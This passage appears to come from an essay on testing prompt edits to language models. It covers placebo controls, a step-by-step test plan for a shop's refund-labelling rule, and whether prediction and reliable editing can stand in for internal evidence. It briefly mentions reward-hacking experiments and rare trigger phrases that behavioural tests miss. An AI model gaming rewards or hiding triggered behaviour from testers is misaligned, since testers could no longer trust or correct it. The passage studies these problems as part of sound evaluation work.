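The edit worked with both models, but comparing it with the first run alone would have exaggerated its effect on Claude Opus 4.8, giving a drop of 44 questions instead of 27. As a side effect, both models more often failed to ask when they should have. Behaviour also changed on the control questions, so the cause might have been any change to the prompt rather than the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a placebo prompt to rule this out. They did use a placebo when they tested the effect of adding a missing page of documentation.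 The new page raised the share of relevant facts in the answers from 0.070 to 0.202, while the share with an unrelated page of the same size was 0.060.

For the shop's refund rule, a full test could go like this:

1. Write down the prediction. Without the rule, the executor should label at least 20 more of 100 emails as refunds when they mention money but don't ask for it back. Real refund requests, delivery emails and the one-word format should stay the same.
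2. Run the original prompt twice to measure ordinary variation.
3. Replace the rule with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "The shop sells lamps and has been open since 1987."
4. Remove the rule. In a separate run, reverse it: "Choose refund whenever the email mentions money."
5. Count the changes on the target emails and on 300 others.
6. Try unusual emails, for example with two requests, in another language, or with "I don't want my money back, just a new lamp".
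7. Repeat everything with the next version of the executor.

If the target labels change as predicted but the executor also starts to mishandle emails with two requests, the rule lets the shop control refund labels, but with side effects. Even if none of the 300 other emails changes, the true rate of unwanted changes could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The sanitisation experiments on reward hacking covered only part of this test, because they didn't include ordinary questions outside the task.

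### Whether prediction and reliable editing are enough

On a pragmatic view, people who can predict a system and edit it reliably don't need to know how it works inside. *Self-CTRL* (2026) judges explanations by this standard. In its example, a model's explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a poor rule, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little.

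Doshi-Velez and Kim write that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice well enough to trust it. But they add that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and that explanations are most useful where such gaps exist.

Tests can miss rare behaviour. If an executor does something harmful on one input in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only a particular phrase triggers the behaviour, tests that don't include the phrase will never reveal it. Even if readers correctly predicted the executor's output on all 100 of the shop's test emails, that would not show whether such a phrase exists.

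Internal evidence might reveal a component that responds to the phrase, but only if researchers look in the right place. They also collect this evidence on a limited set of inputs, so it adds to behavioural tests without making them complete. The pragmatic standard is enough for the shop, where a wrongly sorted email wastes a few minutes of someone's time, provided the shop names the kinds of email and the executor version it tested. A hospital that sorts patients' messages by urgency has more reason to want internal evidence, and it should keep people checking the messages the system marks as routine.
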